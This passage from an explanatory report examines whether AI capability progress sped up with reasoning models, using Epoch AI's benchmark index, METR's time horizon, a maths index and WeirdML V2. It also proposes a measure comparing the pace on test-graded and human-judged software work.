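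Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated: Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines fit each measure best, one for ordinary models and one for the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The exact speed-up is uncertain because several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well.

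Programming and mathematics dominate all three measures. Developers deliberately worked on both, and programs can check answers in both. This pattern is what one would expect if checkable rewards drove the gains. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

Over the same few months that developers changed their use of reinforcement learning, they also let models use more computing power per task and write long chains of reasoning before answering. These changes could improve test-graded work more than other work even if training had stayed the same. A coding agent with more time can run its program, read the error and try again, but running the program doesn't show whether a maintainer will find the code readable. Giving older models as much computing power per task as newer ones would help separate this effect from that of reinforcement learning.

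The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. Models have five attempts to submit working machine learning code, without external tools, and a program grades the results by accuracy. If the new training had helped equally on every task with a checkable answer, progress should have accelerated here too. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains depended on what developers trained for, and some did not transfer even to other automatically graded code. However, the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change.

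None of the four measures tracks judged software work. A fairer test would compare the change in pace on both kinds of work:

$$D = (\text{test-graded pace after} - \text{before}) - (\text{judged pace after} - \text{before}).$$

If test-graded scores went from rising 10 points a year to rising 25, while judged scores went from rising 8 points a year to rising 14, $D$ would be 15 − 6 = 9 points a year. A positive value would show that progress sped up more on test-graded work, though the extra computing time could still be the reason. A value near zero would count against the claim that checkable rewards mainly helped with work that tests can grade.

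Researchers can't calculate $D$ from the existing records because no judged series starts early enough. Of the five models whose patches METR's maintainers graded, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before reasoning models, and one model isn't enough to establish the earlier pace.
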